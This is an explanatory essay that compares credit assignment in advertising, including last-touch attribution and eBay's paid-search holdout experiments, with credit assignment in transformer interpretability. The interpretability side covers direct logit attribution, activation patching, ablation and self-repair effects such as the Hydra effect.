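# What advertising attribution failures teach about crediting the parts of a neural network

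## How credit is assigned to advertisements and to parts of a neural network

Attribution means dividing credit for an outcome among the things that came before it. In advertising, the outcome is usually a sale, and the credit goes to the advertisements the buyer saw or clicked. In interpretability research, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, the outcome is a network behavior, such as completing a sentence correctly, and the credit goes to the network's internal parts. People in both fields can measure what an advertisement or network part visibly contributes, or what changes when it is removed. The two measurements often disagree, sometimes by a large factor.

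### Credit for a sale

A conversion is the outcome an advertiser wants, usually a purchase but sometimes a registration. A touchpoint is one recorded contact between a person and an ad, such as a view or a click. One buyer may have many touchpoints, and an advertiser who pays for all of them wants to know which are worth the money.

The simplest method is last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit for a conversion to the last touchpoint before it. This is a type of rule-based attribution, which divides credit by a fixed formula. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes two other common formulas: equal shares, and an exponential decay that gives more weight to touchpoints closer to the purchase. Suppose a person sees a banner six days before buying, watches a video ad three days before, and clicks a search ad on the day of purchase. Last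 touch gives the search ad all the credit, while equal shares give each ad a third. A decay rule that halves the weight every three days gives the search ad 57 percent, the video 29 and the banner 14. The advertiser has to choose the rate of decay and whether a click should count for more than a view, and can't determine either from the sales record.

Under all three formulas, the shares add up to one sale, whatever effect the ads had. Even if the person had already decided to buy, the three ads split the credit for a full sale.

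Incrementality refers to the conversions that would not have happened without an ad. Suppose 100 buyers clicked an ad and 95 of them would have bought anyway. Last-touch attribution credits the ad with 100 sales, but the increment is 5. Lift is the increment as a percentage of the conversions expected without the ad, here 5 out of 95, or about 5.3 percent. If the campaign cost $1,000, the cost per sale is $10 under last-touch attribution, but the cost per additional sale is $200.

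Lewis and colleagues consider attribution good when it credits each campaign in proportion to the sales it adds. In their example, an advertiser spends $1,000 on a brand-awareness campaign, which adds $2,000 in sales, and $1,000 on ads for specific products, which add $6,000. The brand campaign should therefore get 25 percent of the credit and the product ads 75 percent. If the product ads always came last, last-touch attribution would give them all the credit.

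The gap between 100 and 5 usually comes from confounding, in which something else causes both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other. Someone who already wants running shoes searches for them, sees a shoe ad because of the search, clicks it and buys. The intention to buy leads to both the click and the purchase, so clicks would predict purchases even if the ad had no effect. eBay suspected this was happening with its own search advertising, which led it to run experiments.

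Advertisers can't observe the same shopper both with and without an ad, so they run a randomized experiment with a holdout. They randomly assign each person either to a group that may see the campaign or to a holdout group that may not, then compare the groups' total purchases. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would have bought anyway, and about the same mix of every other trait, recorded or not. In the example, assuming for simplicity that every buyer in the first group clicked, a holdout of equal size would make about 95 purchases, compared with 100 in the first group.

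This method has to count everyone in each group, not just people who clicked, because nobody in the holdout had an ad to click and so there is no matching set of people to compare the clickers with. It also measures only an average effect, so it puts the increment at 5 without showing which 5 of the 100 buyers the ad persuaded. Even that estimate is uncertain at this sample size, because counts near 100 vary by about 10 from chance alone. Reliably distinguishing a 5 percent lift from chance would take groups roughly thirty times larger.

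### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text and computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A standard formula converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of this design that later work on attribution relies on.

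The network represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this list, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's stream separately. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own output to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's stream into logits.

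Because the stream is a sum, the logits are almost a sum as well, but a normalization step just before the final matrix rescales the whole stream. If an analyst holds the scaling factor fixed, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does, every head and every MLP adds its own separate amount to each logit. In this literature, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can measure or replace, whether a head, a whole layer, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the stream that seems to stand for some concept.

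The standard test case for these methods is a small grammar problem. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests the model GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). One way to solve the problem is to list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and 144 heads are few enough for a researcher to test every one.

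Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next word minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model on the same task, presumably because the right name there has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

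The logit difference has two advantages over a plain probability. It cancels out the effect of the many components that raise the scores of both names because a name is likely to come next. It is also additive, like the residual stream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level, but always changes the logit difference by the same amount. The paper also notes that when the wrong name was ahead, damage that flattens the model's scores can look like improvement, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

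### Taking a component away

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and running the network again. The later layers still need numbers in its place, so the researcher has to choose a replacement, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they receive. They instead used the component's average value over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. A third option is to use the component's value on a single different input.

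That third option leads to activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and records how the output changes. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda describe, the researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Mary-and-John sentence (the clean prompt) and a version in which a third person gives the drink, so that no name repeats (the corrupted prompt). The researcher saves the component's activity from one run, substitutes it into the other run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed, then repeats this for every component of interest. Patching can only reveal components whose activity differs between the two prompts, so it will miss a head that registers that the text is in English, however much the model depends on it.

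Patching has two directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads act like an OR gate, either is enough on its own, so noising one leaves the behaviour intact and denoising one restores it. If they act like an AND gate, both are required, so noising one breaks the behaviour and denoising one does not restore it.

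A randomized holdout resembles noising because it withdraws one campaign while all the company's other advertising continues. The counterpart of denoising would be to show one campaign to people who see none of the company's other ads, and the measured effect could be quite different.

Researchers usually test components one at a time and then propose a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for the naming task. Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness.

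### Direct and total effects

Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the logit difference on some sentence. Head B, in a later layer, adds 0 when A is active but 2.5 when A is inactive. How much credit should A get?

One answer is A's direct effect, which is what A's own write to the residual stream contributes to the output when later components are held fixed. To measure it, a researcher ablates A and keeps B at its value from the ordinary run. The logit difference falls by 3. The other answer is A's total effect, which is the change in output when a researcher alters A and lets all later components recompute. The logit difference then loses A's 3 and gains 2.5 from B, so it falls by only 0.5. When a later component changes its output to make up for an ablated one, as B does here, this is called self-repair.

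These definitions follow McGrath and colleagues, who subtract the normal output from the ablated one, so a helpful component gets a negative score. The figures of 3 and 0.5 were calculated in the opposite order, so that a helpful component gets a positive score. In practice, measuring the direct effect hardly requires an ablation, because one can pass A's output through the final matrix and see what it adds to each logit. Wang and colleagues devised a more general method, path patching, which replaces a component's activity only along chosen routes through the network.

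The 3 and the 0.5 resemble the 100 and the 5 in the advertising example, because in both cases removing something with a large visible contribution changes the result only slightly. The resemblance is imperfect. A does write those 3 units, and its direct effect is the result of a well-defined intervention, while last-touch credit is a bookkeeping rule that corresponds to no experiment. The gaps can also have different causes. Most of the 95 buyers had decided to buy before the ad appeared, but B supplies its 2.5 units only when A is removed.

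### A second meaning of "direct" and "indirect"

Many papers on networks use the same terms in a different sense, borrowed from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics that measures how much of a cause's influence travels through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect on the disease is the part that passes through the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest.

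*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this to language models. In its study of gender bias, the cause is a change in the input, such as replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after the original sentence, and about 13 times after the new one. A component of the network takes the place of the aspirin. The direct effect is the change in that ratio when the researchers replace the word but hold the component at its original value. The indirect effect is the change when they keep the original word but give the component the value it would have had with the new word.

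Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from a second input. Ablation papers call the resulting change in output the component's total effect, while mediation papers call it the input's indirect effect through that component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "indirect effect" for the change in output after an intervention on one component. McGrath and colleagues instead use "indirect" only for influence that runs from a component through later ones.

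In an ablation paper, head A would have a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect through B of −2.5, and a total effect of 0.5. In a mediation paper, the whole 0.5 would be called the indirect effect, without dividing it further. The "direct effect" would then be everything the change of input does through routes that avoid A, which is unrelated to A's direct effect of 3 in the ablation sense. From here on, "direct" and "total" have their ablation meanings unless a source's own usage requires otherwise.

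### When the parts depend on each other

The trouble with A and B is that the value of each depends on the other. Interaction is the amount by which one part's effect depends on the state of another part, and it takes four measurements:

interaction = (both on) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (neither)

A head is "on" when it computes as usual and "off" when the researcher ablates it. The pair's contribution to the logit difference in each state is as follows.

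| Head A | Head B | Contribution of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 |
| on | off | 3 |
| off | on | 2.5 |
| off | off | 0 |

The interaction is 3 − 3 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.5. Comparing A's effect with B on (0.5) and with B off (3) gives the same difference of −2.5. A negative value means that the parts overlap, so each matters less when the other is present. If the two heads contributed 3 together and nothing separately, the interaction would be +3.

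Single ablations are badly misleading in the first case. Removing only A reduces performance by 0.5 and removing only B has no effect, which suggests that the pair hardly matters. But removing both reduces performance by 3.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply the formula to one component and everything that carries information around it. In a transformer there is always such a bypass, since the residual stream runs past every component. Write Y(c, r) for the output when the component is in state c and the rest of the network in state r, each either clean or corrupted. Noising measures Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean). Denoising measures Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). Subtract the second from the first and the four terms of the interaction appear, so

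noising = denoising + interaction

and the two directions of patching agree only where the interaction is zero. This also explains some confusing names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising result the natural indirect effect and the denoising result the pure indirect effect, while Pearl's original definition gives the name "natural" to the quantity they call "pure". They also reverse the sign when they compare one head with another, so that a backup like B receives a positive score.

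How much the choice between noising and denoising matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, when the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.513 on a task about completing a year, where the two prompts differed more.

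The same formula applies to two advertisements. One group of people sees both ads, a second sees only the first, a third sees only the second, and a fourth sees neither. If 10 people in every thousand buy with no ads, 14 with either ad alone, and 15 with both, the interaction is 15 − 14 − 14 + 10 = −3 sales per thousand. Each ad adds 4 sales per thousand on its own but only 1 when the other is already running.

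### Running the same case twice

Those four groups contain different people, so the advertiser never sees one person both with and without the ad. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Pearl notes that it makes some direct effects impossible to estimate from an ordinary experiment without further assumptions, because one would have to test the same patients both treated and untreated. Vig and colleagues observe that a neural network does not have this problem. An analyst can set any activation to any value, rerun the same sentence, and subtract one output from the other. The difference is the effect of that change for that sentence, measured without a control group or sampling error.

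McGrath and colleagues describe the network analyst's position as almost the reverse of the usual one in causal research. The analyst knows the entire causal structure, down to the individual parameter, and can read every variable at once, but the variables have no obvious meaning. An advertiser knows what an ad is and what it means to withhold one, while someone studying a network has to decide whether to remove a neuron, a head or a layer, and what to replace it with. After that, testing all four combinations of A and B takes four quick runs on a single sentence.

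## eBay switches off its search advertising

In 2012 and early 2013, eBay ran several tests of its search advertising. In most of them, it stopped buying ads in some places and kept buying them in others. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, who ran the tests while working at eBay's research lab, describe them in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014).

A page of search results mixes ads with free results, which the search engine ranks by relevance. Advertisers pay for each click on their ads but not for clicks on free results. In one of the paper's examples, a Google search for "macys" shows a paid link to the department store's site and, just below it, a free link to the same page. The paid link increases Macy's traffic only if some of the people who click it would not have used the free one.

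### Searches for eBay by name

In March 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and on MSN, Microsoft's search service, for searches containing its own name, such as "ebay shoes". It kept buying them on Google. Blake and colleagues expected eBay to lose little traffic, because someone who types "ebay" is probably already trying to reach the site.

On MSN, paid clicks fell to zero and free clicks rose immediately. Total clicks to eBay were 5.6 percent lower after the change than before it, but shopping varies with the season, so some of that drop might have happened anyway. Google provided a comparison because eBay's ads were still running there. In simplified form, the calculation is

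effect of stopping the ads = (change on MSN) − (change on Google)

The full regression, which also allows for a separate trend on each search engine, estimates that stopping the ads lost eBay 0.529 percent of its clicks from MSN. About 5.1 of the original 5.6 points therefore came from the season and other trends.

That figure covers all clicks, paid and free. Free results replaced roughly 98.5 percent of the paid clicks, although later papers often quote 99.5 percent for this too. The estimate is also imprecise: Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*, give a standard error of 1.77 percentage points, which makes the data compatible with anything from a 4 percent loss to a 3 percent gain.

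The two percentages imply that ads had brought in about a third of eBay's clicks from MSN. Last-touch attribution would have credited the ads with any purchases that followed, but nearly all of those clicks still came after eBay removed the ads. People clicked the free link instead, much as other parts of a network compensate for a removed part in self-repair.

eBay ran two follow-up tests. In July 2012 it suspended the same kind of ads on Google, and total traffic from Google fell by about 3 percent. There was no comparison group this time, so part of that drop may have been seasonal. In January 2013 it switched off the ads in 8 of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable effect on sales. With so few states, though, the test could easily have missed an effect of 1 percent.

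### Searches for everything else

eBay also bid on more than 100 million other keywords, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". These ads had a better chance of bringing in new business, since someone looking for a guitar may not have eBay in mind and may not find it among the free results.

For this test, eBay used a Google feature that let advertisers set bids by area. It randomly chose 133 of the 210 US media market areas and split them into groups of 68 and 65, after discarding several splits in which the two groups' past sales had not moved together. It then flipped a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. eBay stopped bidding on all non-brand keywords for 60 days in the 68 areas, which accounted for about 30 percent of its US traffic.

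Areas with ads had sales about 30 percent higher than areas without them, but the gap had been the same before the test, so Blake and colleagues looked for a change in it. They counted only fixed-price sales because bidders from both kinds of area compete for the same item in an auction, which would blur the comparison.

The company's usual measure was attributed sales, meaning everything a person bought within 24 hours of clicking a Google ad. In the areas without ads, attributed sales fell by 72 percent, and they would have fallen further if eBay and Google had located every user correctly. Total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads raised them by 0.66 percent, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

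### From sales to return on investment

Even a small increase in sales can pay for an ad campaign if the campaign is cheap enough. Let β be the proportional increase in sales that the ads produce, R the revenue with the ads running, and S the amount spent on them. The return on investment is then

ROI = β/(1 + β) × R/S − 1

The first factor is the share of current revenue that exists because of the ads. Multiplying it by R/S gives the revenue gained per dollar spent, and subtracting 1 deducts the original dollar. eBay did not allow the researchers to publish its internal figures, so they used public estimates of $2,881 million in US revenue and $51 million in search spending. With β at 0.0066, each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents in revenue, a return of −63 percent.

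The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −124 to −3 percent, where 0 means that the ads paid for themselves and −100 means that they had no effect on sales. The interval includes −100 and narrowly excludes 0, so the experiment can't establish that the ads raised sales, but it does indicate that they lost money in the short term. A version of the calculation that used dollars instead of logarithms gave −80 percent.

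Blake and colleagues also estimated the return with an ordinary regression of revenue on spending, using data from before the test. Without any controls, 10 percent more spending was associated with about 9 percent more revenue. With controls for area and date, the figure was 1.3 percent. They put the resulting returns at over 4,100 percent and over 1,400 percent, respectively. The table below gives their detailed figures, and its middle column applies the formula's first factor to their estimates.

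| Method | Share of revenue credited to the ads | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without controls | 76% | 4,173% |
| Regression with area and date controls | 31% | 1,632% |
| Experiment | 0.65% | −63% |

### Why clicks tracked the intention to buy

The regressions failed because eBay's spending depended partly on its customers' behavior. A search ad costs money only when someone clicks it, whereas a newspaper charges the same for a print ad however readers respond.

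Suppose unusually many people in Denver want guitars one week. More of them search for guitars and click on eBay's ads, so eBay spends more on advertising there. More people also buy guitars on eBay, including many who would have reached the site anyway through a free link or by typing in the address. Spending and sales rise together even if the ads persuaded nobody, and the regression attributes the whole rise in sales to the spending.

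Controls remove some of this confounding. Date controls remove nationwide swings such as Christmas shopping, and area controls remove lasting differences between a large city and a small one. Neither removes a burst of demand in one area in one week. eBay's experiment solved this problem by cutting spending to nearly zero in 68 areas, regardless of how many people there wanted guitars. Later experiments at Facebook tested whether much richer data on individual users would also solve it.

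In March 2013, Google advised advertisers to take the revenue from sales made through their ads, subtract the cost of the ads and divide by that cost. This calculation has the same flaw as the regressions because it includes purchases by people who would have bought anyway. Blake and colleagues note that publishers, advertising firms and analytics consultants all benefit from larger advertising budgets, and that inflated estimates help to justify those budgets.

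### Lost clicks without lost sales

In the non-brand test, the drop in total clicks was about 58 percent as large as the drop in paid clicks. Free results and other links therefore replaced only about 42 percent of the lost paid clicks, yet sales barely changed.

One reason is that a shopper may click from Google to eBay several times in one sitting, so eBay can lose clicks without losing a shopper. Blake and colleagues therefore also counted visits, with each shopping session as one visit. For every 1 percent drop in visits that began with a paid click, visits from free search rose by 0.5 percent and visits from people who went directly to the site rose by 0.23 percent. They concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the apparently lost traffic had come back by another route.

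Google researchers reported in 2011 that 89 percent of paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. In eBay's results, too, most non-brand clicks were incremental. A perfectly randomized test that counted clicks would therefore have made the ads look effective, although they added almost nothing to sales.

### Who responded to the ads

The ads did influence some people. Blake and colleagues grouped customers by how many purchases they had made in the previous year, and found that the ads significantly increased new registrations and purchases by people who had bought only one or two items, but had almost no effect on people who had bought more often. The ads also had little effect on people who had bought within the past two months, and a large effect on people who had not bought anything for over a year.

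The researchers argue that search ads work by telling people that eBay sells what they want, which regular customers already know. The ads' effect did not clearly vary by type of product. Across 378 product categories, fewer than 5 percent of the estimated effects were significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance alone would produce.

The overall figure of 0.66 percent hides these differences. For example, if new and occasional buyers made 5 percent of all purchases, and ads raised only their spending, by 10 percent, total sales would rise by 0.5 percent. eBay was also paying for clicks by its regular customers. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made 4 percent of their purchases through paid search. The return of −63 percent is an average over everyone who clicked, and ads that reached only newcomers might well have been profitable.

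The calculation also leaves out anything a new customer bought after the test. Blake and colleagues argue that long-term benefits are probably small because eBay spent most of the money on people who already knew the site. This argument is convincing for regular customers but less so for new ones, whose later purchases could be worth far more than their first.

### When rivals bid on the name

A company's free link is a good substitute for its ad only if no competitor takes the ad's place. Blake and colleagues saw no rivals start advertising on eBay's name after it stopped bidding, although some retailers had long bought ads on phrases such as "ebay shoes". Few companies are as well known as eBay, and many face more competition for their names.

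Coviello, Gneezy and Götte (2017), in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, repeated the brand test at Edmunds.com, a car-information site with competitors of similar size. In 2015 the site switched off ads on searches for its own name in 105 of the 210 US market areas, chosen at random, and lost more than half of the traffic the ads had been bringing. In their VoxEU column, *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, the researchers suggest that the missing visitors probably went to competitors who had bid on the word "Edmunds", but say they do not yet know why the result differs so much from eBay's. The experiment measured visits rather than sales, and eBay's non-brand test showed that the two can differ widely.

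*Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) gives more direct evidence about competition, from experiments on Bing with thousands of brands. When no rivals were advertising, an ad on a brand's own name increased clicks to the brand by only 1 to 4 percent, which is close to eBay's result, and the increase was smaller for larger brands. Rivals that advertised took 1 to 5 percent of the brand's clicks when their ads appeared below its own ad, and 18 to 42 percent when the brand did not advertise.

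The last of these figures came from comparing different brands, and brands that choose not to advertise may differ from the rest in other ways. In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, Simonov and Hill (2018) avoided much of this problem by using searches in which Bing had randomly shuffled the ads for its own purposes. Across 1,459 brands, rivals took 1 to 3 percent of searches when the brand's ad was on top and 6 to 20 percent when it was not. The effect at the top of the page was about half what the comparison between brands had suggested. The 2021 journal version narrows the ranges to 1 to 2 percent and 6 to 15 percent.

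A brand's ad and its rivals' ads therefore interact. The brand's ad adds little when rivals are absent and much more when they are present, so neither number alone fully describes the ad's effect. The value of the clicks that the ad keeps from rivals is also uncertain. Simonov and Hill found that 42.6 percent of people who clicked a rival's ad at the top of the page returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6 percent or less of those who clicked the brand's own link.

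Switching off an ad can also bring in new rivals. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, studied five years of bidding on Bing and found that competitors were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a brand's name when the brand did not. For about one brand in twelve, the increase was more than 50 points. Competitors appeared soon after the brand's ad disappeared, which suggests automated bidding. A short test could miss slower reactions, and a company that has never stopped advertising can't tell from its current results page which competitors would appear if it did.

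This threat gives companies a reason to keep paying for ads on searches for their own names even when nobody else is bidding on them. Blake and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since two competitors would both save money if neither bought the ads, but each is tempted to take some of the other's traffic. Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising*, estimate from the 2020 browsing records of a panel of US residents that ads on searches for particular sites and brands produced 28 to 36 percent of Google's search revenue.

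The press covered the eBay findings widely in March 2013. Some companies, like eBay, rarely faced rival ads on searches for their names. Rao and Simonov estimate that about 11 percent of these companies responded to the findings by dropping their own ads on those searches. They found no increase in the sharp on-and-off changes in advertising that would indicate companies were running their own tests.

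## Direct logit attribution and the layers that compensate

Direct logit attribution is the closest equivalent, for language models, to eBay's attributed sales. It credits each component with the amount its output adds to a word's score. It requires no experiment, and like attributed sales, it can give a lot of credit to something whose removal makes little difference.

### Splitting a logit into parts

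The final normalization divides the last token's residual stream by a scale factor σ, which grows with the size of the stream. The final matrix then multiplies the result by a separate list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, the word's output direction. Direct logit attribution applies the same steps to one component's write:

credit of component c for word w = (write of c · output direction of w) / σ

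The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the stream had only two entries, instead of the 768 in GPT-2 small. A head writes (3, 1), σ is 2, and the output directions are (2, −1) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". The head adds (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 to the "Mary" logit and 1/2 = 0.5 to the "John" logit, so it adds 2 to the logit difference.

Direct logit attribution resembles last-touch attribution because it credits only what reaches the output without passing through a later component. An early head gets no credit for supplying the information that a later head uses to find the right name, just as a banner gets no credit for leading to the final click. Heads that write to the streams of earlier tokens always score zero, since only a later attention head can carry their output to the last token's stream. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers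 of a language model, they found large total effects and almost no direct effects.

Here, "last" describes a component's route to the output, not when it runs. Even a head in the first layer can write directly to the output, and dozens of components can share the credit for one word.

### An exact sum

The credits in direct logit attribution add up to the logit because the network computes the logit by adding those amounts, along with the token's original encoding and sometimes a constant, whereas last-touch shares add up to one sale because they are defined to. With direct logit attribution, the analyst doesn't have to choose a decay rate or draw a sample, and the same sentence always gives the same credits.

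Unlike shares of a sale, these credits can be negative. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit of the predicted word among individual MLP units and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted word added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of components that seem to matter for one prediction therefore depends on the denominator. It is 3,000 to 200,000 if contributions are measured against the total of all contributions regardless of sign, but dozens if they are measured against the net.

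The sum is exact only for the run the analyst recorded. Removing one component changes σ, which rescales all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this for every attention head in GPT-2 small by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and redoing the normalization. On average, the change in the correct word's logit differed from the head's credit by 49 percent of the typical effect. In a version of GPT-2 small retrained to work without normalization, the discrepancy was zero. No later head or MLP could respond in this test, so direct logit attribution can be far off even before any other component compensates.

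### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of a model's layers with the effects of ablating them. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the logit of the model's top word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and let the later layers recompute.

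Ablating a layer was expected to do at least as much damage as its direct effect implied, since ablation also removes information that later layers might need. For most prompts and layers it did less damage, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, the researchers recalculated every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a slightly later one to add much more to the top word's score, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

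The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a straight-line relationship with the direct effect explained 92 percent of its variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete it was. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that they came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

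### Single heads and ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads while models processed ordinary text, usually a million tokens of it. They defined

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families, though it was usually incomplete. The amount for a given head varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

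Some of this repair came from normalization. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, which lowers σ to a new value σ′ and makes the other contributions count for more:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component's output has changed.

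Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough guide because they had to clip each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Later heads and MLPs accounted for the rest of the compensation. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons had large effects. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Rushing and Nanda gave no overall figure for these neurons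 because small changes in the setup could alter it.

They also warn that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests a related concern in an image model by comparing ablations with random disturbances of the same size. In that model, compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

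### Credit for output that later layers erase

Later components can also cancel earlier ones without any ablation. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. One head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and its output stays almost unchanged through the second layer. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer then remove about 91 percent of it. Hiding the first-layer head's output from those six heads stopped most of the erasure.

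Direct logit attribution credits the first head as if its output had not been removed. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts that exploit this, including "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head got substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, using 300 samples, its credit stayed about the same, so the credit can't reflect anything the head had picked up from the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the credits of the other high-scoring heads they tested.

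The sum is still correct, because the erasing heads have negative credits that offset the first head's positive one. Interpreting one credit without the others is a mistake. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking direct logit attribution against activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers. They studied only one head in a very small model, but later work found similar behaviour elsewhere.

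In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Scaling one layer's output up or down made the next layer's opposition rise or fall almost in proportion, so the first layer's output was causing the correction. GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on circuits, was one of the two exceptions. The study measured directions in the stream and doesn't establish how badly the correction distorts credits for particular words.

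*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives an example from question answering, where models had to find a relevant passage in a longer text. Some heads added a lot to the correct answer's logit but drew mainly on text outside that passage. Removing them hurt performance about as much as removing random heads, while removing heads that drew on the passage itself caused a steep drop.

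### Self-repair and model size

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that self-repair weakened with size in the Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in sentences like the Mary-and-John example, aiming for a similar loss of direct contribution in each model. If self-repair had grown stronger with size, ablation would become less informative as models improved.

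| Pythia model (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models made up for slightly more than the entire loss, which is why their numbers are negative. The larger models made up for less than half of it.

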